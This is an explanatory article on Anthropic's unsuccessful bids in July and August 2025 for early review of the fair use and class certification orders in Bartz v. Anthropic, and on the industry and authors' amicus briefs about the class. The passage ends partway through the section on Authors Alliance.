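# Anthropic's attempt to appeal the class order in Bartz v. Anthropic, and the industry briefs that supported it

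## The class order of July 2025 and the ways to appeal before trial

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a copyright case about books that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, downloaded from pirate libraries. In July 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, let it go forward as a class action on behalf of the copyright owners of a vast number of those books. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, to review his order before trial. Technology trade groups filed briefs warning that such class actions could ruin the AI industry, and authors' groups answered them. The parties settled in August 2025, before the Ninth Circuit ruled.

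### The lawsuit and the fair use order

Three authors filed the suit on August 19, 2024: the novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. They later added two companies, Andrea Bartz Inc. and MJ + KJ Inc., through which Bartz and Johnson market their work. Alsup recounted the events behind the suit in his fair use order of June 23, 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. That month or the next, cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2024 Anthropic began buying print books in bulk, and contractors cut off the bindings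 and scanned the pages.

Fair use is the doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without the owner's permission. Alsup held that copying books to train language models was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a print copy that Anthropic had paid for and then destroyed. But he did not excuse the pirated copies, which Anthropic had kept in a permanent central library whether or not it trained on them. That left a trial on those copies and the resulting damages, including whether the infringement was willful. He wrote that buying a book later would not undo the theft, though it might affect the damages. He had only denied Anthropic's motion on the pirated copies, since the plaintiffs had not asked for judgment in their own favor. But three and a half weeks later, the U.S. District Court for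 the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) described Anthropic as "liable for all pirated copies regardless of whether they were used for training".

### Who was in the class, and why Alsup certified it

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a group, and the outcome binds every member who does not opt out. A court must first certify the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Alsup certified the class in Bartz on July 17, 2025. It included every legal or beneficial owner of the exclusive right to reproduce any book in the versions of LibGen or PiLiMi that Anthropic had downloaded. A beneficial owner is typically an author who has transferred that right to a publisher in return for royalties, so the author and the publisher of one book could both be members.

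The order counted a file as a book only if the work had an ISBN, the number that identifies a published edition, or an ASIN, Amazon's own product number. The work also had to be registered at the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The identifiers made it possible to match a file to a registration. The five-year limit mattered because courts presume that the facts on a registration certificate are true if the work was registered within that time. Registration before the download or within three months of publication secured the owner's right to statutory damages.

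A copyright owner can recover statutory damages without proving any loss. Under section 504(c) of the Copyright Act, they ordinarily run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful. Alsup also noted a floor of $200 for a user who reasonably believed the use was fair. An owner would recover once per work, however many copies Anthropic had taken. A jury would first decide Anthropic's state of mind and then choose a figure within the matching range, considering factors such as actual losses and deterrence. The willful maximum is 200 times the ordinary minimum, so nobody could say in July 2025 how much Anthropic would owe for a given number of books.

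Alsup refused to certify two other classes that the authors had proposed. The first covered Books3, for which Anthropic had no separate catalog, only filenames, some of them private shorthand such as "math". Of the 196,640 files in Books3, 1,284 were empty and about 3,750 more held only part of a book. The second class covered the scanned books, for which the fair use order had already ruled out the main ground for recovery.

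The harder question for LibGen and PiLiMi was predominance, the requirement that questions common to the class outweigh those that differ from member to member. Copyright classes have usually failed on this point because who owns a work, whether the copyright is valid and what the defendant copied can all vary from one work to the next. *Class-Wide Relief*, by the lawyers Naydonov, Davies and Lee (2025), counts around ten attempts since 2003 to certify a class in an intellectual property case, nearly all unsuccessful. In one of them, against YouTube, the judge called the proposed class a "Frankenstein monster". The exceptions included a 2005 class against backers of the file-sharing service Napster, and Alsup thought *Bartz* was very close to that case. In *Bartz*, one company had downloaded millions of files in a couple of episodes and kept them all, and he saw no sense in trying that conduct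 millions of times.

Alsup had fairly strong evidence that the books could be identified. Anthropic had downloaded a catalog along with the LibGen files. Each row gave a book's title, author, ISBN and hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Anyone could recompute the hash to check that the file was the one listed. Anthropic's expert pointed to ten files out of five million that contained no book, and declined to estimate whether errors in the catalog exceeded one percent. Alsup held that against Anthropic, which had all the files. For mislabeled books, the authors' expert Ben Zhao proposed hashing the longer sentences of a known book and searching Anthropic's copies for the same codes, with a human reader settling doubtful cases. Alsup expected the damages evidence to be common to the class as well, since Anthropic had offered nothing to suggest that its state of mind differed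 from book to book.

Alsup had less evidence about ownership. He spent more than three of the order's 31 pages tracing the rights in just six books by the three named authors, and ruled that Bartz and Johnson could not represent the class themselves because they had transferred their rights to their companies. Graeber and the two companies became the representatives instead. To handle rival claims to the same book, Alsup relied on a procedure in which each claimant would swear to owning the right or receiving royalties from it, and would send a copy of the claim to the publisher and anyone else with a possible interest. No money would go out for 70 days. If a competing claim arrived, the judge or a jury would decide it, and if such conflicts became overwhelming, the court could decertify the class. Alsup predicted that disputes would be very rare because authors and publishers do business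 together and would resolve them. He based this on his own "experience (of fifty years)" and cited no data on publishing contracts.

The timetable was short. Anthropic had to hand over its data on the titles by August 1, and both sides had to agree on a form of notice by August 15. The authors' lawyers then had until noon on September 1 to file the works list, a table of every qualifying book with its author, publisher, registration details and identifier. Certification depended on that list. Only once it existed could notice go out, by mail and email, to each listed book's author, publisher and registered owner, and to presses across the country. Notice would also appear in a trade journal. Trial was due to start on December 1, 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, expected the main question at trial to be how much the jury would award in statutory damages.

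### How to appeal before a final judgment

A party that loses a ruling in a US federal court normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over. Congress adopted this final-decision rule to keep appeals courts from reviewing a dispute piece by piece, as the Washington Legal Foundation explained in *In the Ninth Circuit Not All Litigants Are Created Equal* (2015). Early appeals take time and money, and the outcome of the trial may make the question on appeal irrelevant.

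A party that waits for a final judgment to appeal a class order may never get one. A defendant facing one enormous trial may settle first, and a plaintiff who is denied certification may have a claim too small to pursue alone. According to *Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23(f)* (Klonoff, 2025), defense lawyers pressed for a way to appeal sooner, and plaintiffs' lawyers opposed it because they feared it would mostly help defendants. The result was Rule 23(f), which since 1998 has let appeals courts choose to hear an immediate appeal of an order granting or denying class certification. The losing side has 14 days to petition, which for Alsup's order meant July 31. Neither the petition nor the appeal pauses the case unless the trial judge or the appeals court orders a pause.

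The appeals court has complete discretion over whether to take such a case. The Ninth Circuit's guidelines come from the Ninth Circuit's *Chamberlan v. Ford Motor Company* (2005), a case about cracking plastic engine parts, in which the judges began from the premise that review should be rare. They named three situations that would ordinarily justify it:

- The class ruling raises an unsettled and fundamental question of class action law, one that matters beyond the case and would probably escape review at the end of it.
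- The ruling is manifestly wrong, and the error is plain from the petition itself. Usually this means that the trial judge applied the wrong legal standard or ignored a controlling precedent.
- The ruling is a death knell, meaning that it would in effect end the case whatever the merits, and it is also questionable.

Alsup's order fits the description of an unsettled legal question better than that of a manifest error. Appeals courts had said very little about copyright classes, and Naydonov and colleagues noted that the Ninth Circuit had turned down a Rule 23(f) petition in one of the few copyright class actions that judges had certified, a suit against the broadcaster Sirius XM over old sound recordings. Alsup's findings about catalogs and hashes applied the law to a detailed record, and the Ninth Circuit had warned in *Chamberlan* that errors of that kind seldom qualify as manifest.

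Alsup had declined to weigh the size of the damages, because Ninth Circuit precedent forbids a trial judge to deny certification merely because the potential liability is enormous. A court of appeals can consider it under the death knell ground for a Rule 23(f) petition, but the defendant has to prove that the liability would force it to settle. Ford lost its petition against a class of well over 100,000 people seeking about $100 million because it had filed no declarations or financial documents showing that a company of its size would have to settle. Other circuits can be just as demanding. Klonoff describes a 2019 case in which the Sixth Circuit refused review to a hospital company facing hundreds of millions of dollars in liability because its annual revenue was in the billions. According to the fair use order, Anthropic's revenue was over one billion dollars a year. Whether the class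 threatened to ruin it therefore depended on how many works were on the list and how much a jury might award for each within the statutory range.

Rule 23(f) covers only class rulings, so to appeal the fair use order before trial Anthropic needed section 1292(b) of the federal judicial code. Under that section, the trial judge must first certify that the order involves "a controlling question of law", that there is "substantial ground for difference of opinion" on it, and that an immediate appeal may materially advance the end of the case. The appeals court must then agree to hear the appeal. Anthropic first had to persuade Alsup that his own ruling was open to serious doubt. Klonoff points out that the need for the trial judge's consent is a large part of why section 1292(b) rarely helped defendants in class actions before 1998.

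### The odds, the wait and the test for a pause

Most Rule 23(f) petitions fail, and the Ninth Circuit is one of the harder places to bring one. Klonoff found that it granted about 20 percent of the 205 petitions filed there from 2020 through 2023. It reversed the trial court in 14 of the 24 resulting appeals it had decided by the time he counted. Morrison & Foerster, which later joined Anthropic's defense, found a similar overall rate for 2018 to 2021 in *How Do Rule 23(F) Petitions Fare In The Ninth Circuit?* (2022), but the court granted 29 percent of plaintiffs' petitions and only 13 percent of defendants'. That gap was widest in the first two years, so the 13 percent figure may understate a defendant's chances in 2025. Outsiders filed briefs on only 4 percent of the petitions in the firm's data. The court granted those petitions four times as often as the rest, though the firm cautioned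 that strong petitions may attract more support.

Two judges usually decide a petition, typically in a brief order without reasons. Morrison & Foerster put the average wait at about 85 days, with 17 percent of petitions taking more than 120. Counting from July 31, 85 days ends on October 24 and 120 days on November 28, the Friday before the trial. If the court allowed the appeal, full briefing, argument and a decision on the class order would still follow, so without a pause the trial would almost certainly happen first.

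In July 2025, Anthropic (2025) moved for a stay, a court order that pauses a case. The motion relied on the four-part test in the Ninth Circuit's *Leiva-Perez v. Holder* (2011), an immigration case about a man trying to stop his deportation while he appealed. A court asks whether the applicant has made a strong showing on the merits, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. A "fair prospect" of success, or a substantial case, is enough to meet the first part, and the applicant need not show that it will probably win. The judges reasoned that a stricter rule would force a court to prejudge the questions that a stay gives it time to consider. A mere possibility of success is still too little, and because defendants' petitions succeed perhaps one time in eight, an applicant would have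 to explain why its own was better than most.

The applicant faces a higher burden on irreparable harm, which it must show is probable. Without that showing, the court must refuse the stay, however strong the appeal looks. Even if the applicant shows probable harm, the court still weighs all four considerations together and may refuse.

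## Anthropic's requests for review and a pause, July and August 2025

Between July 14 and August 13, 2025, Anthropic asked twice for early review of Alsup's orders and twice for a pause in the meantime. *Declaration of Court Appointed Class Counsel Rachel Geman and Justin A. Nelson* (2025) records when Geman and Nelson, the authors' lead lawyers, opposed each request.

| Date | Court | What Anthropic asked for | Authors' opposition |
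| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 14 | Alsup | Permission to appeal the fair use order under section 1292(b), or else a chance to seek reconsideration | July 28 |
| July 24 | Alsup | A stay during any early review | July 28 |
| July 31 | Ninth Circuit | Review of the class order under Rule 23(f), in case No. 25-4843 | August 14 |
| August 13 | Ninth Circuit | An emergency stay until it ruled on the petition | August 25 |

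### The request to appeal the fair use order

In its section 1292(b) motion, Anthropic (2025) raised two legal questions. One was whether a court should judge copying by its ultimate purpose or judge each step separately. Alsup had treated the permanent library as a separate use from training. Anthropic argued that it had downloaded the books to develop language models, and that Alsup should have judged the downloading by that purpose. In its August 4 reply, Anthropic (2025) added that it had kept the files because it trains one model after another and would otherwise have had to download and process the books again.

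The other question was whether taking a book from a pirate site counts strongly against fair use. Alsup had doubted that anyone who could have bought a book could justify downloading it from such a site. Anthropic argued that a fair use defense always involves copying without permission, so it should not matter that the pirate site had no permission either. It also pointed out that most leading AI companies were accused of the same kind of downloading.

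Anthropic had good evidence that judges disagreed. Two days after the fair use order, Vince Chhabria, a judge on the same court, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which involved some of the same pirate libraries. Chhabria considered the downloading in light of the training it served and found it fair. Anthropic claimed that it would have won before him too, but that is uncertain because his ruling depended partly on the evidence the plaintiffs brought. IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Asks Judge Alsup's Permission to File Interlocutory Appeal* (2025) reports that they had failed to show significant harm to the market for their books.

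MediaPost's *Anthropic Presses For Fast Appeal In Copyright Fight* reported that the authors called the questions "fact-bound" and said Anthropic wanted to "jump straight to the Ninth Circuit". In response, Anthropic cited *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court held that judges decide whether a given set of facts amounts to fair use. But a court still needs the facts to apply that rule, and Anthropic disputed an important one. As a fallback, it asked Alsup for leave to seek reconsideration, arguing that there was no evidence of a general-purpose library and that the authors had never claimed there was one.

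In a footnote to its reply, Anthropic offered to show that it used the LibGen books to run a filter that helps keep copyrighted passages out of Claude's answers. It meant this as proof that any library only supported model development. However, filtering is a different use from training, and Alsup had found that training was only one of the uses for which Anthropic kept the books.

Alsup had scheduled a hearing on the motion for August 28, but he gave his opinion of it on August 11 in the *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He agreed that the case "bristles with important issues" of fair use, but he wanted the Ninth Circuit to review them on a full record after a trial, rather than through Anthropic's "self-serving and sanitized declarations".

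Alsup's main complaint was that Anthropic still had not said which of the pirated books it had trained on. The company had copied only some subsets of them for training but had kept them all. Alsup wrote that many of the books had contributed nothing to any model, and that this might be true of most of them. As he read Anthropic's proposed rule, an AI company could keep any number of pirated books as long as it trained on some of them. He thought this conflicted with the part of the fair use test about how much the copier took for its stated purpose.

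Alsup also cited an answer Anthropic's lawyer gave at the summary judgment hearing. Alsup had asked about a person who pirates a book supposedly to review it, and the lawyer said he would want to know whether that person kept the copy afterwards. Anthropic had kept its copies even after deciding never to train on them again. In response to the complaint that he had invented the library theory himself, Alsup noted that the authors had called the downloading a standalone infringement and that Anthropic had told outsiders it was building a "research library".

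The missing facts matter a great deal to whether the downloads served only to train models, but less to whether a pirate source counts against fair use. An appeals court could probably have answered the second question without knowing what happened to each book. But the appeal could not go ahead without Alsup's consent, which he seemed very unlikely to give after August 11.

### The petition against the class order

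Anthropic filed its Rule 23(f) petition, which did not require Alsup's consent, on the last day allowed. It first pointed to differences between the books. According to Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025), these included who owned each copyright, whether it was valid and properly registered, and what damages were due. Anthropic put the class at up to seven million claimants.

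The authors answered that Alsup had applied Rule 23 carefully, and that Anthropic had conceded in its summary judgment motion how much the class had in common. By their account, Anthropic had argued there that acquiring books for training was categorically fair use. This is a good answer on fair use, since Anthropic had defended all its downloads with one argument. It does not help with ownership, because a fair use defense does not establish who holds the rights to a particular book.

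Anthropic's second objection also concerned ownership. Rule 23 requires a "rigorous analysis" before a judge certifies a class, and Anthropic argued that Alsup had relied on his own 50 years of experience instead. His prediction that authors and publishers would rarely dispute a claim did rest on experience alone, but the criticism is unfair to the order as a whole, which discussed catalogs and hashes at length. On August 11 Alsup answered these concerns only by saying that the class order had dealt with them fully. He added that certification still depended on the works list and the notice plan, which the parties had not yet filed.

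In its third argument, Anthropic objected to Alsup's statement in the class order that it was liable for all the pirated copies. It told the Ninth Circuit that he had used a class ruling to decide the merits, contrary to Supreme Court precedent, and had shut out its fair use defense. The authors accused Anthropic of trying to "shoehorn" a fair use appeal into a petition about the class.

Anthropic was right about the sentence, since the fair use order had not found it liable. On August 11 Alsup quoted the disputed passage and wrote that Anthropic would have "every opportunity to perfect its affirmative defense at trial". The jury would find the facts, and he would use them to decide whether the copying was fair. This plan is hard to reconcile with "is liable", but it gave Anthropic much of what it wanted on this point and left the Ninth Circuit less to correct.

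Anthropic's last argument to the Ninth Circuit was the death-knell argument, that the class order put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute*, 2025). It put its possible liability at hundreds of billions of dollars. In its stay motion a week earlier, it had written only of billions.

The larger figure depended on how many books qualified. Anthropic had downloaded roughly seven million files, but the class order excluded duplicates, unregistered works and books without an identifier. If seven million works had qualified, a jury could have awarded up to $30,000 each, or $210 billion, without finding willful infringement. With one million works, the maximum for willful infringement, $150,000 each, would have come to $150 billion. At the ordinary minimum of $750 each, seven million works would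 have cost Anthropic $5.25 billion and one million works $750 million.

Unlike Ford in *Chamberlan*, Anthropic filed financial evidence. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic appeals largest copyright class action certification*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, declared that the company had raised $15 billion to date and expected to lose money in 2025 on revenue of no more than $5 billion. He also thought it "very unlikely" that Anthropic could get an appeal bond for the full amount of possible damages.

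An appeal bond is a bonding company's promise to pay the judgment if the loser's appeal fails, and the company normally wants collateral from the loser first. Without a bond, the winner can usually start collecting right away. Since the bond ordinarily covers the whole judgment, a defendant with a good appeal may still be unable to prevent collection before the appeal is decided. Ed Lee, a law professor quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic's piracy could make its copyright battle existential*, thought Anthropic would struggle to fund a bond for many of the possible awards. In the worst case, he said, it would have to file for bankruptcy or find new investors.

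Mealey's *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici's Attempt At Immediate Appeal* (2025) reports that the parties had agreed to cap the bond at $5 billion. This gave the authors a strong reply to Rao's declaration, which concerned a bond for the full amount. Anthropic would no longer need one that large. But $5 billion was still a third of all the money Anthropic had ever raised, and the cap did not limit the judgment itself. The cap made an ordinary appeal after trial much more realistic, but a company afraid of losing that appeal would still have had good reason to settle.

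On August 21, Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to file a reply to the authors. The court had not acted on the request when the parties settled.

### The request for a pause

In its stay motion of July 24, Anthropic described three kinds of irreparable harm. It would spend heavily preparing for a class trial that an appeal might make pointless. Millions of people might receive notices that the court would later have to correct or withdraw, which would damage Anthropic's reputation. The trial could also end in a verdict that threatened the business.

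Anthropic argued that the authors would lose little by waiting, because they wanted money and could collect it later. It cited three earlier cases in which Alsup had granted stays. It also called itself the smallest of the language model companies facing such suits, and said it should not have to go to trial before an appeals court had given any guidance. The authors told Alsup that Anthropic had "no basis for a stay" and was trying to deny them their day in court, according to Law360's case page, *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC*.

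Alsup refused the stay. He called the threat to the business a "doomsday calculation" because it assumed that Anthropic would lose on every point, lose badly, and then need a bond large enough to put it out of business. He wrote that the jury might just as well clear Anthropic, and that any large loss would reflect the scale of the wrong.

This reasoning works better against the stay than against the death knell argument. An applicant for a stay has to show that harm is probable, and harm that depends on several separate defeats may well not be. But even a fairly small chance of ruin can make a defendant feel forced to settle, and Alsup did not discuss that. He also said nothing about wasted preparation or damage to Anthropic's reputation, beyond noting that the authors would pay for the notices. He did not separately consider the harm to the authors or the public interest, and did not have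 to after finding no irreparable harm.

Anthropic had also suggested that Alsup was rushing the case so that he could retire. He confirmed that he hoped to take inactive status around the end of the year, but denied rushing. He had set the December 1 trial date at the first scheduling conference, in October 2024, and had never changed it. That reasonably answers the charge that he sped the case up, but the schedule was fast from the start, with a trial date nearly a year earlier than the authors had first proposed, according to PPC Land.

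Judge Alsup left on schedule. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025), written in December, he said he expected to take inactive status within days, and he left a pending fee dispute to his successor. A stay of even a few months would probably have put the trial before a different judge.

### The calendar and the emergency motion

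Anthropic estimated that a decision on its petition would take around three months, the Ninth Circuit's usual pace, and possibly more than 120 days, so it might not come until "near, during, or after" the trial. Alsup replied that, by the same estimate, the Ninth Circuit could finish its review before trial.

A ruling on the petition three months after July 31 would come a month before the December 1 trial date, so Alsup was right about the petition's timing, except in the minority of cases that take more than 120 days. If the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an appeal, the trial could go ahead on schedule, but if it agreed, the appeal would barely have begun by the trial date.

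Even a ruling on October 31 would have come too late to save Anthropic most of the work. The parties had to finish gathering facts by August 29, file any motions for judgment without trial by October 1, and finish gathering expert evidence by October 3. The notices would probably have gone out by October 31 too, since they could follow soon after the authors filed the works list on September 1.

On August 13, two days after Alsup's refusal, Anthropic filed an emergency motion asking the Ninth Circuit for a stay. The motion focused on the class notices. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Emergency Appeal to Delay AI Copyright Trial* (2025) reported Anthropic's argument that telling up to seven million people they might belong to the class would irreparably harm its reputation. The stay would last only until the Ninth Circuit ruled on the petition, and Anthropic reserved the right to ask for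 another if the court took the appeal, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic files emergency motion asking 9th Circuit to stay Bartz lawsuit*. Anthropic asked for a decision by September 2, the earliest date on which Alsup could order the notices to go out.

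## The briefs from technology groups, libraries and authors, August 2025

Outsiders to a case file amicus briefs to inform or persuade the court. Few Rule 23(f) petitions in the Ninth Circuit attract any, but Anthropic's had drawn five by August 8, 2025, eight days after the company filed it. A sixth, supporting the authors, followed on August 21.

Trade groups wrote two of the five briefs. TechNet (2025), a network of executives from more than 100 technology companies, filed one jointly with four other organizations: AI Progress, a coalition of leading AI developers; the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents internet and communications firms; the Consumer Technology Association, which runs the CES trade show; and Engine Advocacy, which advocates for startups. NetChoice (2025), an association of online businesses, filed the other. Its members include Google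 and Meta, the defendant in *Kadrey*, according to MediaPost's *Silicon Valley, Digital Rights Groups Back Anthropic In Battle With Authors*.

The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a nonprofit that promotes technology and startups, wrote the third brief. The fourth came from Authors Alliance, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two library associations and Public Knowledge. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic supported by amici briefs in 9th Circuit* (2025) lists the fifth, from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance.

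### Whether one trial could cover millions of books

TechNet's group argued that copyright claims need individual proof. An owner has to show a valid copyright and unlawful copying, and the defendant can contest each claim, for example by arguing that the claimant never owned the right or that the copying was too slight to matter. The group quoted a judge who called copyright claims "poor candidates for class-action treatment" in litigation against YouTube, where many users had uploaded the works. Anthropic had copied whole books in bulk, so a defense of trivial copying would have been hard to make, but the group's point about ownership was much stronger.

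TechNet and the Foundation also argued that fair use can differ from book to book, because a court has to consider the kind of work and how the copying affects its market. The Foundation asked whether a subscription database carried each title, whether the author licensed text mining, and how the copying affected print and ebook sales. It noted that Anthropic's engineers had chosen different subsets of the books because some were more valuable for training than others.

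The Foundation's brief cited *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 decision on photocopied journal articles, as precedent. Those articles came from a few journals and served a single research purpose, yet the trial judge still looked at the market for some of them before finding infringement. But the Foundation itself said the judge examined a representative subset, and a court could do something similar with books. Anthropic had also defended all its downloads with one argument about their purpose.

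The Foundation had a stronger objection to Alsup's comparison with the Napster class. That class had 27,000 members, all in a rights-management group that was already in contact with them. In *Bartz*, the authors' lawyers would have to find owners all over the country. This difference matters for notice, but it doesn't affect whether Anthropic treated the books alike.

The Foundation also complained that Alsup had left basic questions open, such as how long a company may keep books for training and whether it may keep them for later research. Although it supported Anthropic, the Foundation conceded that Alsup might be right that the company should have deleted the files once it decided to stop training on them. These are good reasons to want guidance from an appeals court, but most of the questions would have the same answer for every book, so they do little to show that the books needed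 separate trials.

### The trillion-dollar figure

The groups on Anthropic's side gave very different estimates of what it might owe. Authors Alliance wrote of tens of billions of dollars, TechNet and NetChoice of hundreds of billions, and the Foundation of more than $1 trillion, about 17 times Anthropic's $61.5 billion valuation. The Foundation's figures come from multiplying a number of works by an award per work:

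| Works | Award per work | Total | Basis for the award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 million | $150,000 | $1.05 trillion | Maximum for willful infringement |
| 7 million | $23,848 | About $167 billion | Average award in past cases |
| 7 million | $750 | $5.25 billion | Ordinary minimum |
| 5 million | $750 | $3.75 billion | Ordinary minimum, with full overlap between the libraries |

The last row accounts for the Foundation's lowest figure, "nearly $4 billion". If every PiLiMi book was also among the five million LibGen files, removing duplicates leaves only five million works. Anthropic had used that number to estimate damages when it opposed class certification, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in the class order.

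Full overlap is unlikely, because Anthropic's engineers compared the two libraries and downloaded only the PiLiMi files they thought were missing from LibGen. Many duplicates still got through. Anthropic's expert searched for 82 popular titles and found 65, 70 and 78 of them in the three pirate collections, counting Books3. Whichever two counts belong to LibGen and PiLiMi, at least 53 of the titles must have been in both. Anthropic also had 11 files of the named authors' work from the two libraries, but these held only five different books. Popular books probably had more duplicates than obscure ones, so this ratio can't be applied to the whole collection.

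Even apart from duplicates, seven million was an upper bound, and the works list that would narrow it did not exist yet, so the Foundation's $3.75 billion was not a true minimum. The class eventually covered nearly half a million works, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, or about a fourteenth of the number in the briefs. But half a million works at $150,000 each would still come to $75 billion, so correcting the count does not refute the argument that Anthropic faced ruin.

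The $150,000 maximum also required a finding of willful infringement, and the authors had evidence for one. When PiLiMi became available, Anthropic's cofounder told colleagues it was "just in time", and one of them answered "zlibrary my beloved", a reference to the pirate site that PiLiMi copied. A jury could easily have held these messages against the company. But a finding of willfulness would only have raised the maximum, and the jury could still have chosen $750.

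An average award looks like a more realistic basis for an estimate. The Foundation took its figure of $23,848 from a 2022 study of statutory damages in copyright cases by Brady, Germano and Sprigman. But none of those cases involved close to seven million works, and a jury that would award $23,848 for one book might well be unwilling to award that much for each of millions.

Using the maximum award, TechNet's group wrote that the damages could exceed the gross domestic product of any of 171 countries, including Switzerland, and could far exceed the $206 billion that tobacco companies agreed in 1998 to pay over 25 years. The tobacco comparison is between a negotiated settlement and the most a jury could award. At the average award, damages for seven million works would have been less than the tobacco settlement.

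### Whether certified classes settle regardless of the merits

The liability figures mainly supported the death knell argument. TechNet and the Foundation both cited a 2010 article by the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who wrote that "virtually all" certified class actions end in settlement unless a judge dismisses them before trial. The Foundation also cited a 1987 study by Bryant Garth, in which 78 percent of certified class actions settled, compared with 15 percent of proposed class actions that were never certified.

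Garth's gap is large, but judges do not certify classes at random. Weak cases are more likely to fail before certification, which helps keep the second figure low. Fitzpatrick's remark leaves out the cases that defendants won before trial, so it mainly shows that class trials are rare. It also appears on the second page of an article about settlements and lawyers' fees, which suggests that it was background and not one of his findings. Neither source shows whether defendants with good defenses settle as often as those with bad ones.

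TechNet's evidence also helps to meet the *Chamberlan* ground for unsettled questions of class action law. If certified cases nearly always settle, for whatever reason, appeals courts will seldom see a class order after a final judgment. Since most leading AI companies faced accusations of similar downloading, the class certification question clearly mattered beyond this case. NetChoice warned that Alsup's order could become a template for other copyright classes, and I don't see a good answer to that in the authors' reported arguments.

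The Foundation compared copyright law with two other laws that set fixed sums per violation. Under all three, a modest sum for one person becomes very large across a class, whatever the actual harm. A federal law on unwanted phone calls allows up to $1,500 per call, and an Illinois law on biometric data allows up to $5,000 per scan. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action under the Illinois law.

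The Foundation wanted courts to decide fair use before they certify a class. The Second Circuit threw out a class order in 2013 because the lower court had not done so in *Authors Guild v. Google*, a suit over Google's scanning of library books. Alsup had ruled on fair use for training before he certified the class, but he had left Anthropic's defense of the pirated copies for the trial. The company therefore faced a certified class over those copies without knowing whether its defense would succeed.

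The Foundation proposed two narrower remedies in case the Ninth Circuit would not undo the class altogether. One was a class on liability alone, under Rule 23(c)(4), which would leave ownership, willfulness and damages for later. Anthropic could then have defended the downloads without risking an immediate damages award, although the pressure to settle would have returned if it lost. The proposal also has a gap, because an owner cannot establish infringement without proving ownership. The class trial could therefore have decided whether the copying was fair use, but not whom Anthropic had to pay.

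The other remedy was a bellwether trial, a test trial on a few claims, to examine harm to the market for books. Alsup could then have redrawn the class on a fuller record. The trial would have given both sides a better idea of what the claims were worth, but its result would not ordinarily have bound the owners of other books.

### Investment, national security and free speech

TechNet's group warned that investors would avoid AI companies exposed to liability on this scale. It reported that American generative AI firms had received $53.6 billion in venture capital from 2019 to 2024, compared with $6.8 billion in Europe. These figures show how much money was at stake, but not how investors react to lawsuits. Authors were already suing AI companies in 2024, but no class of this size had been certified.

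The Foundation did have evidence on investors' reactions to the litigation over Napster. Media and entertainment companies received 10.3 percent of US venture investment from 1995 to 2000, but 4.5 percent from 2000 to 2005, after a court issued an injunction against Napster. The dot-com crash came in the same period. Measuring these companies' share of total investment allows for the general fall in funding, but the crash may have hit media startups harder than others. The category also included far more than digital music.

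To account for the crash, the Foundation cited law professor Michael Carrier's 2012 study of 31 executives. According to the Foundation, the study controlled for the crash and still found an overwhelmingly negative effect, and one venture capitalist called digital music a "wasteland". This is decent evidence that copyright suits frightened some investors, but we can't estimate from 31 people's accounts how much investment the suits prevented.

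Napster's investors also had a particular reason to be afraid, because copyright owners sued the company's backers personally in the litigation that Alsup used as his model for the class. The injunction against Napster threatened its whole business. A new AI company could avoid this kind of liability by buying its books, because Alsup had held that training on books was lawful. The comparison with Napster works better for companies that had already downloaded pirated books and could not undo it.

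The Foundation predicted that open-source AI development would move abroad, and cited a 2024 German ruling that allowed copying for an open collection of six billion captioned images. But that collection came from the open web, so the ruling is little guide to whether German courts would excuse downloads from a pirate library.

The Foundation argued that lawsuits against AI developers could harm national security. The Defense Department buys AI from commercial developers and had just announced a partnership with Anthropic. If lawsuits badly weakened those developers or kept new ones from raising money, the Foundation said, defense agencies might come to depend on foreign suppliers, as they had for microelectronics. The department did rely on private companies, but the Foundation offered no evidence that a class action would drive American suppliers out of the market.

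NetChoice based its argument on the free speech rights of people who use AI. The First Amendment protects receiving information and creating expression, and people use AI tools for both, for instance to translate documents or draft blog posts. NetChoice compared these tools to ink and paper, citing a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on those materials. It also relied on the Supreme Court's view that fair use helps keep copyright compatible with free speech. It argued that a class action that forced AI companies to settle would shape fair use for the whole industry before any court had considered users' rights. It cited a 2022 case in which the Sixth Circuit agreed to review a class order partly because of First Amendment issues.

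This argument would have been stronger against a ruling that training was unlawful. Alsup had ruled that it was lawful, and nothing in the class order stopped anyone from using Claude. The remaining claim was for money over pirated copies, and a newspaper has no First Amendment right to take newsprint without paying. Users would suffer only if the damages led companies to withdraw or weaken their products, so NetChoice's argument depends on the same disputed predictions about ruin and investment.

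### Tangled ownership and authors who disagree

Authors Alliance (2025) and its partners had different concerns. Authors Alliance has more than 3,000 members who want to share their work widely, and many of them probably belonged to the class. The Electronic Frontier Foundation is a civil liberties group, and Public Knowledge campaigns for open access to the internet and to knowledge. The American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries represent more than 100,000 libraries.

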